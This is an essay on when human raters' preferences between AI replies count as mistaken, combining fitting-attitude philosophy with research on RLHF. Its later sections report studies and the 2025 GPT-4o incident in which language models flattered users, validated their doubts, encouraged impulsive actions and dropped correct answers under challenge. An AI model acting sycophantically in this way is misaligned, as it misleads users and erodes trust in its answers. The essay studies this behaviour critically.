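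In *Which Attitudes for the Fitting Attitude Analysis of Value?*, Deonna and Teroni try to solve this problem for emotions. They argue that if anger were a perception of offensiveness, nobody could use it to explain what "offensive" means. So they describe anger without using the concept of offence, as a feeling of being ready for hostility. They explain when anger fits by starting from particular cases. You are reading on a park bench when a man sits down very close to you and talks loudly on his phone, apparently unaware of you. Your anger fits if you are responding to these facts, which in the circumstances amount to an offence. You might build up the concept of an offence from many such cases.

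It is hard to do the same for preference, because it may have no typical bodily readiness. A patient who prefers the less painful of two operations might be ready to avoid both. The second half of the method looks more promising. We could begin with cases where it is clear what a preference should respond to, such as two replies that differ only in that one gets a medicine's dose wrong. Someone who prefers the accurate reply because it is accurate doesn't first need a general idea of betterness.

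Some philosophers accept the circle. David Wiggins thinks we can still learn something about value from a circular account, because it shows how value is connected with what people feel. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, keep the analysis for "admirable" and "delightful" but give it up for plain "good". The circle matters less to the designers than to a philosopher who wants a definition. The designers only need it to be true that a preference for A is correct when A is better. People can agree on that even if they disagree about which of these facts explains the other.

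### Which comes first, fit or value

On fit-first accounts, A is better because it is fitting to prefer it, whereas on value-first accounts, it is fitting to prefer A because it is better. The value-first account sounds more natural, since Maya would presumably defend her preference by pointing out what is good about A. But a defender of the fit-first account can reply that she is pointing to A's kindness, which makes it fitting to prefer A without any further property of betterness.

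The main argument for putting fit first is that it can explain what is admirable, shameful, enviable and so on with one relation, whereas we otherwise seem to need separate basic facts about each. One objection is that value seems able to exist without anyone to respond to it. In a case based on an example of Krister Bykvist's, a world with happy egrets and no creatures able to prefer anything still seems better than a world in which the egrets are in pain. The usual reply is that it is fitting for *us* to prefer the happy egrets, even though nobody in their world can.

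Rowland (2022), in *Value-First Accounts of Reasons and Fit*, sets out problems for accounts that explain all fitting attitudes by value. With enough evidence, it would be fitting to believe that a football pitch has exactly 8,294,400 blades of grass, though neither the fact nor the belief has any value. It can also be fitting to envy someone, though there seems to be nothing good in itself about envying her. These problems don't affect the narrower claim that it is fitting to prefer what is better, so explaining fit by value is easier to defend for preference than for attitudes in general.

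Partiality is a problem for both orders, because it seems fitting to prefer your friend's rescue to a stranger's even though neither rescue is better. Olson argues that the friendship gives you a reason for the preference without making it fitting, much as a demon's threat might give you a reason to value a cup of mud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as less convincing for the friend than for the mud, because friendship seems to merit the preference. Michael Smith holds that what is better can differ from person to person, but most philosophers think it can't. Neither solution is widely accepted.

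Rowland explores an indirect account that may offer another solution. On this account, an attitude is fitting if it accords with a standard that it would be better, in itself, for people to be guided by. It resembles rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules it would be best for people to accept. Perhaps it is better for people to follow a standard that lets them favour their friends. But Rowland doubts that the indirect account explains as much as its fit-first rivals.

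Until someone solves the problem, it seems safest to limit the standard to people who compare things from a neutral position. Raters often do. For example, all ten raters are strangers to the grieving daughter.

### Better as an answer to a bereaved person

A critic may accept all this and still object that the standard gives almost no guidance. Someone who wants to know whether a dog is dangerous can look at its teeth and how it behaves around strangers, but wouldn't yet know what to look at if the question were only whether one thing is better than another. Philosophers call words like "dangerous" and "cruel" thick, because they describe as well as evaluate, and words like "good" and "better" thin.

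A thin standard still allows for mistakes. A belief is correct when it is true, for example. Nobody can work out from this when the last train leaves, but a person's belief about the train can still be wrong. We have to look at a timetable to find out whether it is, and the designers need something similar to check whether one reply is better than another.

Peter Geach argued in 1956 that things are good only *as* something, such as a toaster or a barista, and that we know what to look for once we know what the thing is. John Rawls similarly proposed that a good thing of a certain kind has the properties it is rational to want in such a thing, given what people use it for, to a higher degree than usual. To compare A and B this way, we have to say what they are. If they are answers to a bereaved woman who has asked whether an earlier call would have saved her father, it is rational to want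 an answer that doesn't mislead her or hurt her more than necessary. A rater who prefers A because it is longer is then mistaken, unless the extra length helps the woman.

This makes the standard much more useful, but there are two difficulties. First, each reply belongs to more than one kind. A may be better as consolation and B better as an answer to a factual question, and nothing about the replies determines which comparison the rater should make. The designers have to choose, or argue from what the woman needs. Second, something can be good of its kind and still not worth having. Geach's point applies to bombs as well as toasters, and a reply could be excellent as manipulation, so we would still want to ask whether anyone should want a thing of that kind. Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way build this question into their account, on which something is good as a toaster if it is fitting for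 anyone who should want a toaster to value it.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

So far the clearest mistakes have involved a false belief or a failure to respond to the facts. Derek Parfit tried to describe a preference that is irrational even though the person believes nothing false. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains like anyone else, except those that will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows the pain will be his and just as bad as on any other day, and he doesn't think Tuesdays are special. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would.

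If Hume is right, this preference doesn't conflict with reason. Parfit thinks it is plainly irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. If Parfit is right, the sceptic can't trace every mistaken preference to a mistaken belief.

Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the case persuades us partly because Parfit tells us so little about the man. If he is otherwise like us, his indifference will probably clash with much else that he cares about, and he will be making a mistake by his own standards. To test Parfit's claim, we have to imagine someone whose indifference fits with everything else he values. Street argues that such a person would be extremely strange, and that once we imagine him in detail, it is no longer obvious that he is making a mistake. On her view, what matters to a creature depends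 on what it values, and it is a contingent fact that human beings care about their Tuesdays.

Parfit's verdict is hard to reject, since the man will hate the pain when it comes and can't point to anything about it that makes it matter less beforehand. But this objection is decisive only if a preference needs support from its object, which Hume and Street deny, so the example can't settle the dispute alone. In practice, the two sides would often agree. For example, a rater might object to invented facts in every reply except those written on a Tuesday. Parfit would say that the day makes no difference to which reply is better, and Street would expect the exception to conflict with the rater's own reasons for caring about accuracy.

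### Mistakes without independent facts about value

People who deny that there are facts about value independent of our attitudes can still call some preferences mistaken. Subjectivists explain value by how people would respond under conditions described without words like "good" or "ought". On a simple version, A is better than B if anyone who knew all the relevant facts and thought them over would prefer A. Maya's preference is then mistaken if it wouldn't survive better information and more thought. The designers could partly test this by giving her an emergency doctor's assessment and a day to think. But if everyone would prefer A under ideal conditions, a subjectivist of this kind can't say they are all wrong. Brentano can, because on his view value depends on correct attitudes, not on the ones people have or would have.

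Expressivists hold that calling a preference mistaken expresses the speaker's attitude, such as opposition to preferring that way, rather than describing the preference. Rabinowicz points out that they can accept that the better is what it is fitting to prefer, if they can give their own account of "fitting". They can also say that Maya and a rater who chose B really disagree, because their attitudes conflict. Olson notes that Brentano similarly explained disagreement as one person accepting what another rejects. Mark Schroeder objects that expressivists who appeal to conflicting attitudes assume what they need to explain, namely why two attitudes should be inconsistent in the way two beliefs are. If they can answer him, they can use the same standard as everyone else, though they will understand it differently.

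### Preference and emotion compared

The six features of emotions listed earlier provide a way to check how far the comparison holds.

1. **A formal object: a partial match.** Betterness can do for preference what danger does for fear, but people have to settle what the options are supposed to be good as before they can apply it. If a preference is only a tendency to choose or a difference between two likings, it has no formal object of its own.
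2. **Response to grounds: a good match.** People change their preferences when they learn more about the options, and can usually say what they prefer about one of them.
3. **Proportion: mostly missing.** We can judge the size of a danger by how likely and how severe the harm is, and criticise a fear as too strong for it. There is no similar measure of how much better A is than B. The gap in Bradley and Terry's model doesn't provide one, since it may reflect only how many people chose each reply. A rater who marks a trivial difference as "much better" has gone wrong, but in less extreme cases it is hard to say what the right amount would be.
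4. **Fit without warrant, and warrant without fit: a good match.** A father might choose the worse car seat because a reputable safety report contains a misprint. His preference is warranted but doesn't fit. If he had picked the better seat for its colour, his preference would fit by luck.
5. **Fit without usefulness: a good match.** A bribe can make it worth Maya's while to prefer A, but it doesn't make A a better reply.
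6. **Conflict with one's own judgment: a partial match.** Kriegel describes someone who wants his boss to be embarrassed while believing that it would be bad in every way. Preferences that consist in being struck by one option as better can conflict with judgment like this. But if Maya's preference just is her belief that A is better, it can't conflict with her judgment in the way that dread of flying does, because it is that judgment.

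## Checking the beliefs and reasons behind a preference

If the designers can't tell whether reply A is better than reply B, they can still ask Maya why she prefers A. If she answers that A is medically accurate because heart attacks like the father's are always fatal, her preference rests on a false belief. Even Hume would agree that she has made a mistake, though he would say the mistake is in the belief. She might instead answer that the company pays a bonus to raters who agree with the majority. She may be right about the bonus, but it has no bearing on which reply is better.

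### Preferences that rest on false beliefs

A preference that rests on a false belief may still fit by luck. Suppose another rater chooses B because he wrongly thinks everyone survives a heart attack if the ambulance comes quickly. Even if B is the better reply, the designers can learn little from his vote, because he would have chosen B for the same reason even if it were worse.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters' preferences depend on their beliefs about what the AI system in training can do, as well as their beliefs about the options. Their example is a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that makes a mistake there could go over the edge. If a rater wrongly assumes that the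 car will drive perfectly, she may prefer the cliff road, and training on her preference could produce a car that crashes.

The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that raters consider only what happens in each clip. A later model assumes that they judge each action by how well things would go if the system acted perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect system with whatever system the rater has in mind. They also prove a limit on the harm a false belief can do in a simple setting, where raters make no random errors and the trained system follows every preference. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by an amount δ, the system's expected total reward falls short of the best that training on those comparisons could achieve by at most

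δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, an error of one point can cost up to ten.

In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained a system to cross a grid with a goal in one square and cliffs in two others. In some versions, the system sometimes moved at random. The simulated raters assumed a rate of random moves, which could be right or wrong. Accurate assumptions usually gave the best results. A system that never moved at random averaged 7.92 points when the raters knew this, and no more than 3.49 when they didn't. But a false belief sometimes seems to be more useful for training than a true one. When the true rate was 10 per cent, raters who wrongly thought the system never moved at random trained it better than raters who knew the rate (3.11 points against 1.47).

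Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs affect real people. They recruited 259 participants to compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Every clip showed legal driving, but in each pair one car saved time, for example by overtaking, while the other drove more cautiously. Before the comparisons, one group watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. After quality checks and balancing, each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

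People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the control group didn't differ significantly from either group. The crash video might have made people nervous about driving in general, without changing their beliefs about this car. To check, the researchers asked participants which skills the car needed to learn, and used a language model to score the answers. People who had seen the crashes expressed more concern about safety. This suggests the video changed their beliefs about the car, but the researchers didn't show that the people whose beliefs changed most also changed their preferences most.

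A rater who prefers the cautious clip hasn't necessarily made a mistake, even if the other clip shows better driving. The instructions told participants that their preferences would help to improve a self-driving car, and the cautious clip may be better training for a car that can't overtake safely. Similarly, Maya might think B is the better reply but choose A because she expects the model to get medical explanations wrong if it learns to give them. The designers would misread her choice if they took it to mean that she thinks A is the better reply.

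Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters what the system currently does. They stress that the examples should be representative, because designers who hid the system's failures would be manipulating the raters.

### The demon and the cup of mud

A preference can also have a bad basis even when all the beliefs behind it are true. In an example adapted from the philosopher Roger Crisp, an evil demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud, and you rightly believe him. His threat seems to be an excellent reason to value the mud, but it doesn't make the mud any good.

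The example is a problem for Scanlon, who explains value by reasons. On his account, if the threat counts as a reason to value the mud, the mud is valuable. The demon could also threaten to kill you *for* valuing something good, which wouldn't make the thing any worse. He could make similar threats about admiration, love or preference, for instance by threatening to kill anyone who doesn't prefer A to B. Philosophers therefore need a way to exclude wrong-kind reasons like the threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several attempts.

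Derek Parfit and others have argued that the threat is only a reason to *want* to value the mud, or to get yourself to value it if you can, and not a reason to value it. A common argument for this view is that a fact can be a reason for an attitude only if you could have the attitude for that reason, and it is hard to see how anyone could value mud because of a threat.

Mark Schroeder's example of Nate shows what is wrong with this argument. Nate loves surprise parties but hates them if he knows about them beforehand. If his friends are waiting next door to surprise him, there seems to be a reason for him to want to go there. But he can't want to go for that reason, because learning of the party would ruin the surprise. The principle therefore excludes a good reason along with the demon's threat. Many philosophers also find it implausible that a threat of death doesn't count in favour of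 valuing the mud.

Another proposal, that right-kind reasons concern the object and wrong-kind reasons concern the attitude, fails in both directions. It correctly classifies the threat about the mud, which concerns what will happen if you value the mud, not the mud itself. But if the demon will kill you unless you admire *him*, his threat is a fact about the object of your admiration, and it still doesn't make him admirable. Conversely, if you will soon learn more about a decision, that is a good reason not to form an intention yet, though it concerns forming the intention and not whether the act is worthwhile. Raters could face something like the demon who wants admiration. If reply A ended with a promise of a gift voucher for any rater who chose it, the promise would be a fact about A, but it wouldn't make A a better answer to the grieving daughter.

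A third proposal is that right-kind reasons bear on whether the attitude represents its object accurately. This gives the right answer about the mud, because the demon's threat is no evidence that the mud is good. But the proposal works only if every such attitude represents its object as having some value, which is controversial for desire and would be for preference if preferring is only a tendency to choose. The proposal also brings back Ross's circle, since preferring A would have to mean representing A as better.

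Many philosophers now appeal directly to fit. On their view, a right-kind reason helps make an attitude fitting, and the demon's threat doesn't, because it doesn't make the mud worth valuing. Some critics reply that they have no independent grasp of what "fitting" means. Others, including Schroeder, think reasons have to explain fit. But all sides agree that the threat adds no value to the mud.

### Reasons to click and reasons to prefer

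Unlike the demon, who demands an attitude, an employer sees only clicks. If the company pays raters a bonus for agreeing with the majority, and Maya expects most of them to choose A, she has a reason to click on A even if she prefers B. She can collect the bonus without changing her mind. Her click would then misreport a preference that may be correct. A wish to finish early can have the same effect, as with the inattentive answers discussed earlier.

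The opinions of other raters can be relevant, though. If Maya learned that nine emergency doctors had chosen B, their agreement would be some evidence that B was better, unlike the bonus, which only makes it profitable to agree.

Study designers can give people a reason to answer sincerely. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot and then chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in one of their later conversations. They knew that one of their choices would take effect for a randomly selected 1 per cent of them, so they could lose out by giving an answer they didn't mean. An incentive like this makes the report more reliable, but it doesn't improve the reasons behind the preference. Someone who wanted the same chatbot because it flattered him would also have had a reason to answer sincerely.

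### Flattery

Flattery is harder to deal with than a bonus, because it can change what people prefer, not just what they report. Researchers call a language model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them too much. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues showed that models could abandon correct answers when challenged and gave more favourable feedback on work that users claimed as their own. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues also found that human preference data can favour replies that agree with the user, even when those replies are no more truthful.

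In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions.

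This was the company's early assessment, not an experiment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The case still illustrates the difference between two of the readings of a majority vote. The trial users may have accurately reported that they liked the new model, but OpenAI was wrong to treat their liking as strong enough evidence that the model was better.

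Experiments show more clearly why people approve. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used four disputes from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being the poster and read a reply that took either their side or the community's. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The version published in *Science* in 2026 adds an experiment with 801 people, some of whom believed that a human had written the reply.

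In all three experiments, people rated the replies that took their side about 9 to 15 per cent higher. These replies also made them more convinced that they were in the right, by 62, 43 and 25 per cent, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent. Believing that a human had written the reply didn't significantly change the effects on people's judgments of themselves. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". In the 2025 version, they did so about as often as other participants did for the critical chatbot.

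Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. Every reply either approved or disapproved, so people may have been marking down criticism instead of rewarding flattery. The ratings also don't show that people preferred the worse reply in every case. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody knew whether the participant had behaved badly. The imagined disputes are better evidence because a Reddit community had judged them, though its judgment can be wrong.

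Naveed and Fain's results suggest that dislike of criticism explains a good deal. They tested four versions of one language model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the ordinary version got no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the model. In a second study, 198 people got feedback from it on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already fairly agreeable, and on one set of test questions it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time.

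In a separate test where a simulated user kept challenging its answers, the accuracy-first version was 81.9 per cent accurate, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one. But participants never saw this test. They discussed questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, so their ratings don't show that they preferred false answers. The accuracy-first version may also have actually been less respectful, although it was instructed to be polite. If so, participants who marked it down for this had a reason of the right kind.

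In these studies, people judged replies addressed to them. The ten raters in the case of the grieving daughter are strangers to her, and neither reply flatters them. Flattery is therefore more likely to distort users' thumbs-up data than hired raters' comparisons, unless the raters are judging their own conversations.

### When comfort is a good reason

A good feeling is sometimes the right kind of reason for a preference. People who answer a bereaved daughter should usually try to comfort her, so the fact that A would comfort her counts in its favor. If Maya prefers A for that reason, she is responding to something that matters. But if she prefers it because reading it makes Maya herself feel better, her feeling is at most evidence of how the daughter would feel.

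When users rate their own conversations, the person rating is also the person who was comforted. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which Cheng and colleagues hadn't done. In one of their studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated it about half a standard deviation higher for understanding and care, and nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation higher for validation. They didn't rate its practical advice as significantly better. In another study, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one received 54.6 per cent of the choices, and people who picked it tended to say that it understood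 them best.

Those people may not have made a mistake. The researchers asked them which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to, and being understood is a good reason to keep talking to one. But designers would be making a mistake if they took those choices as evidence of which chatbot gives better advice.

But people may also be poor judges of how much a comforting conversation will help them. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. They felt no more understood by other people than users of the neutral chatbot did, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A user who rates a reply as soon as she has read it can't take such effects into account. In its first post about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted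 that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Comfort may also depend on the user not knowing how easily the model gives it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT. Some users found its validation therapeutic, while others complained that its feedback meant nothing if it would validate any position. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that people's preferences may shift once they can see that a model is being sycophantic, much as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

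Reply A has a similar weakness. It would comfort the daughter by telling her something that nobody knows to be true, and she might feel worse if she found out. Someone could say that the comfort still counts in A's favour but the unsupported claim outweighs it, or that the comfort counts only if it would survive her learning that the claim is unsupported. On either view, Maya was right to consider comfort, and the remaining question is how much weight it deserves here. B also offers some comfort, since it explains why people so easily miss the signs.

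### Stating the reason openly

The designers can test a rater's reason by asking whether, if she stated it openly, it would support the claim that the reply is better. Reasons that pass still need checking, because a reason of the right kind can rest on a false belief.

| Maya's reason for choosing A | Would it count towards A's being better? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "What it says about the heart attack is true." | Yes | Whether anyone could know this |
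| "It would comfort her." | Yes | Whether the comfort depends on the unsupported claim |
| "It's longer." | Not by itself | Whether the extra words tell her anything useful |
| "It agrees with what I think." | Not by itself | What her own view is based on |
| "The model would copy B badly." | Only if she is choosing what to train on | What the model can actually do |
| "I get a bonus for agreeing with the majority." | No | What she would choose without the bonus |

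Length can be a proxy for a real reason to prefer a reply, such as a warning that the shorter reply lacks. In Naveed and Fain's email study, people expanded their drafts more after feedback from the accuracy-first version than from the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly. Designers could test whether raters respond to length itself by padding a reply with repetition and seeing whether its ratings rise.

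The test can't define "better", because it uses the word. It also doesn't help much if raters don't know their own reasons, and few people would say they chose a reply because it flattered them. Specific questions may work better than asking for reasons. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots for sycophancy easily told the more sycophantic ones from the less sycophantic, with a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. So designers could ask raters which reply they prefer and also whether a reply agrees with the user more than it should.

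It also matters who hears the reason. Nate's friends can't tell him about the surprise party without spoiling it, but anyone else they told would see why he should go next door. Similarly, a rater might prefer a gentle reply that would lose its effect if someone explained to the daughter why each sentence was there. The rater's reason passes if it would persuade someone choosing a reply on the daughter's behalf.

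## Telling mistaken preferences from permissible disagreement

Two raters can have true beliefs and good reasons and still disagree. Suppose the designers drop reply A and compare reply B with a new reply, C, which is just as truthful. Maya prefers B because it is warmer, and her colleague Tom prefers C because it explains more clearly why people miss the signs of a heart attack. If a preference is correct only when the preferred option is better, and what is better is the same for everyone, at least one of them is mistaken.

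The philosopher Graham Oddie finds this kind of result incredible. On the fitting-attitude analysis of "better", everyone who responds fittingly must have the same preferences, because their preferences all match the same facts about value. In his example, Erin grew up beside a wetland full of egrets and leaves her hedge fund job to protect it. Tammy keeps her own well-paid job and gives her spare money to save the takahē, a rare New Zealand bird. If saving the takahē's habitat would do more good, Erin's preference is a mistake, and it seems she should want to return to the hedge fund and donate her earnings to save the takahē. If the two projects are exactly as good as each other, both women should be indifferent between them and might as well choose by tossing a coin.

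Erin's mistake, if she has made one, may be hard to excuse as innocent. People usually make innocent mistakes because they lack information, and Erin may know everything relevant about both birds. If she has still done nothing wrong, the standard of correctness must leave some room for choice.

### Ranges of permitted strength

Joshua Gert suggested in 2004 that an attitude can be fitting at a range of strengths, so people may favour a thing more or less strongly within limits. On his view, X is better than Y if the weakest fitting attitude to X is stronger than the strongest fitting attitude to Y. If the ranges overlap, a person may favour either one more.

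An example with numbers shows how this works and where it fails. Let each reply have a score out of ten for warmth and another for clarity, and add a third truthful reply, D, which is rather cold and rather muddled. Raters may give warmth any weight w from 0.3 to 0.7, and clarity gets the rest. How strongly a rater favours a reply is then

w × warmth + (1 − w) × clarity

| Reply | Warmth | Clarity | Total | Total if w = 0.3 | Total if w = 0.7 |
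|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 5 | 5 + 3w | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 8 − 3w | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C, made slightly clearer | 5 | 8.5 | 8.5 − 3.5w | 7.45 | 6.05 |

Gert's account gives the right answer for the first three replies. B and C are both better than D, because nobody may favour either of them by less than 5.9. The ranges for B and C overlap completely, so Maya's and Tom's preferences are both permissible.

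The last row is a problem for Gert's account. The clearer version of C is as warm as the original and easier to understand, so everyone should prefer it. But its range (6.05 to 7.45) overlaps the original's (5.9 to 7.1), so on Gert's account it isn't better. The ranges don't show that each rater applies the same weight to both versions. A rater who favours the original at 7.1 must have a weight of 0.3, so she will favour the clearer version at 7.45.

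Choosing different ranges wouldn't fix this. Suppose we also make B slightly warmer, at 8.5. Each improved reply should be better than its own original, but not better than the other original. To represent this with ranges, the highest strength for the original B must be at least as high as the lowest for the clearer C, which must be above the highest for the original C. The highest for the original C must in turn be at least as high as the lowest for the warmer B, which must be above the highest for the original B. So the highest strength for the original B would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

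### Permissible orderings

Rabinowicz replaces Gert's account with one based on whole rankings. He considers every ordering of the options that a person may permissibly have and looks for what those orderings have in common.

- X is better than Y if every permissible ordering ranks X higher.
- X and Y are equally good if every permissible ordering ties them.
- X and Y are on a par if some permissible orderings rank X higher and others rank Y higher.

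The idea of parity comes from Ruth Chang, who argued that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. (Rabinowicz also allows orderings with gaps, in which a person has no preference between two options and isn't indifferent between them either.)

In the example, each permitted weight produces one ordering. B beats C when 5 + 3w is greater than 8 − 3w, which happens when w is above 0.5. Some orderings therefore rank B above C and others rank C above B, so the two are on a par. Both beat D at every weight, and the clearer version of C always beats the original, as it should.

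Parity is different from a tie. If B and C were equally good, even a slight improvement to C would make it better than B. But when C's clarity goes up to 8.5, B still wins for any weight above about 0.54, so the order still depends on the rater. A larger improvement would settle the order. If C scored 7 for warmth and 9 for clarity, it would beat B by 7.6 to 7.1 even at the weight most favourable to B, and Maya's preference for B would become a mistake.

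This requires a different standard of correctness. On Rabinowicz's account, a preference is mistaken when no permissible ordering contains it. If a preference were correct only when its object was better, Maya and Tom would both be mistaken, because neither B nor C is better than the other. The two standards have the same implications when one option is better, but on Rabinowicz's, people may prefer either option when the two are on a par.

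But preferences that are permissible individually can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a rater prefers C to B, and B to the clearer version of C. The first preference requires a weight below 0.5 and the second a weight above 0.54, so no single weight allows both. If she changed her mind between the two questions about how much warmth matters, she has done nothing wrong. If she holds both preferences at once, she has to give up at least one, though the model doesn't determine which.

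### Where the limits come from

The limits of 0.3 and 0.7 are stipulated. If the permissible weights ran only from 0.55 to 0.7, B would be better than C and Tom would be mistaken. Rabinowicz's account explains what a permissible disagreement is, but the designers have to argue for the limits from the case itself. It seems clear that warmth should count for something in a reply to someone whose father has just died, but not for everything when she has asked a question. It is much less clear why the limit should be 0.7 and not 0.75.

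Some mistakes can be identified without settling the limits on how raters may weigh warmth and clarity. If only those two qualities matter, a rater who prefers D to B is mistaken under any weighting, because D is worse on both. Designers can look for such cases before they debate harder ones.

A critic may also doubt that there is any latitude here. Perhaps warmth deserves a weight of exactly 0.52 and nobody can know it. B would then be slightly better than C and slightly worse than the clearer version of C, and one of the two raters would be wrong. People who simply didn't know the right weight would hesitate between B and C, and would still hesitate after C was made slightly clearer, so their hesitation doesn't prove parity. The best reply is probably that nothing about bereavement seems able to fix the weight so precisely. This falls far short of refuting the critic, but the designers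 don't need to settle the question. If nobody can find out which rater is mistaken, they have no grounds for marking either rating as an error.

Reply A is a harder case for them. Suppose it scores 9 for warmth and 8 for clarity. It then beats B at every weight, but only because neither score reflects that its central claim has no support. Support could be a third quality that raters may trade against the others, in which case some permissible orderings might put A first, and at least some of the seven who chose it would have made no mistake. Or a reply whose central claim has no support might have to rank below any decent reply that avoids this, in which case all seven are wrong. There is a good case for the stricter rule here, because the daughter asked a factual question and has no way to check the answer. But that case has to be argued separately, because the rule doesn't follow from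 the idea of parity.

### Whether preferring means judging better

A common objection to this account is that parity can't consist in both preferences being permissible, because both would be mistakes. The reasoning is that to prefer B to C is, at least in part, to judge that B is better. If the replies are on a par, neither is better, so Maya's and Tom's judgments are both false, and an attitude that involves a false judgment can't be fitting.

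This objection is strongest against the views that make preferences most like emotions. Mulligan describes preferring as being struck by one thing as better, and Kriegel's reading of Brentano suggests that it is a way of taking one thing to be better. On either view, a preference between two things on a par seems to misrepresent them.

The simplest reply is to deny that preferring involves such a judgment. Maya can say "C is just as defensible, but I prefer B" without contradicting herself. People say this sort of thing about careers, cities and names for their children, but nobody can sensibly say "C is the true answer, but I believe B". Anyone who defines "better" in terms of fitting preference already needs this reply to escape Ross's charge of circularity. But if preferring involves no claim about the replies, it is harder to see why preferring D to B should be an error. Rabinowicz's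 account would have to treat it as breaking a requirement rather than as getting the facts wrong, which is compatible with Naar's view of fit but not Tappolet's.

Another solution keeps the judgment but weakens it. In preferring B, Maya may judge only that B is better on a reasonable weighting of warmth and clarity. Tom can judge the same of C, and both judgments are true. The word "reasonable" is essential, because without it a rater who cared only about length could truthfully say that the longest reply is best on *his* weighting. With it, preferring D to B involves a false judgment, but preferring B to C doesn't. This solution seems to have the smallest drawbacks, since it keeps the link between mistaken preferences and mistaken claims.

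Oddie considers a third possibility, that preferences are appearances of value from a particular position. When two trees are the same height, the nearer one takes up more of your view, and someone at the other end of the field sees the reverse. You are both seeing accurately. If preferences are like this, Erin's wetland can rightly appear more valuable to her than to Tammy. Oddie admits that talk of distance between a person and a value is somewhat metaphorical. The proposal also doesn't help much with Maya and Tom, who are both strangers to the daughter and differ only in how much they care about clarity.

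### A parent at the riverbank

The idea of a position does seem relevant when people have ties to what they are comparing. Suppose a mother on the bank sees two children drowning, one of them hers, and only one can be rescued. It would be strange to call her mistaken for preferring that her own child live, though rescuing either child would be equally good.

Most people think the mother *ought* to prefer her own child's rescue to the other child's, and that she has a reason for this that a passer-by doesn't have. Parity doesn't explain this. If the two rescues are equally good, every permissible ordering ties them, so she isn't allowed to prefer her own child's. If they are on a par, she may prefer either one, and so may a passer-by.

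One solution is to make value relative to persons, so that her child's rescue is better relative to her and the other child's is better relative to his own parents. Some consequentialists, who hold that what people ought to do depends on how good the outcomes are, use this idea to explain special duties to family and friends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics including Mark Schroeder question whether the idea makes sense. "Better relative to her" isn't supposed to mean that she thinks the outcome is better, or that it is better for her, and the critics can't see what else it could mean. Defenders answer with a version of the fitting-attitude account, on which an outcome is better relative to someone if she ought to prefer it.

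On this solution, a preference still has to match what is better. But if all betterness is relative, as Michael Smith holds, we can't say that the two rescues are equally good without saying relative to whom. Other defenders avoid this problem by accepting both relative and neutral value, but they must then explain how the two are connected.

The alternative is to keep value the same for everyone and make fit relative to the person. Some emotions already work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts awe, which an awesome thing merits from anyone, with shame, which a shameful act merits only from the person who did it and perhaps from those close to them. In some cases, preference may be more like shame. The mother ought to prefer her own child's rescue, the other child's parents ought to prefer that child's rescue, and the passer-by ought to be indifferent. The rescues are equally good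 because someone without ties to either child should be indifferent between them.

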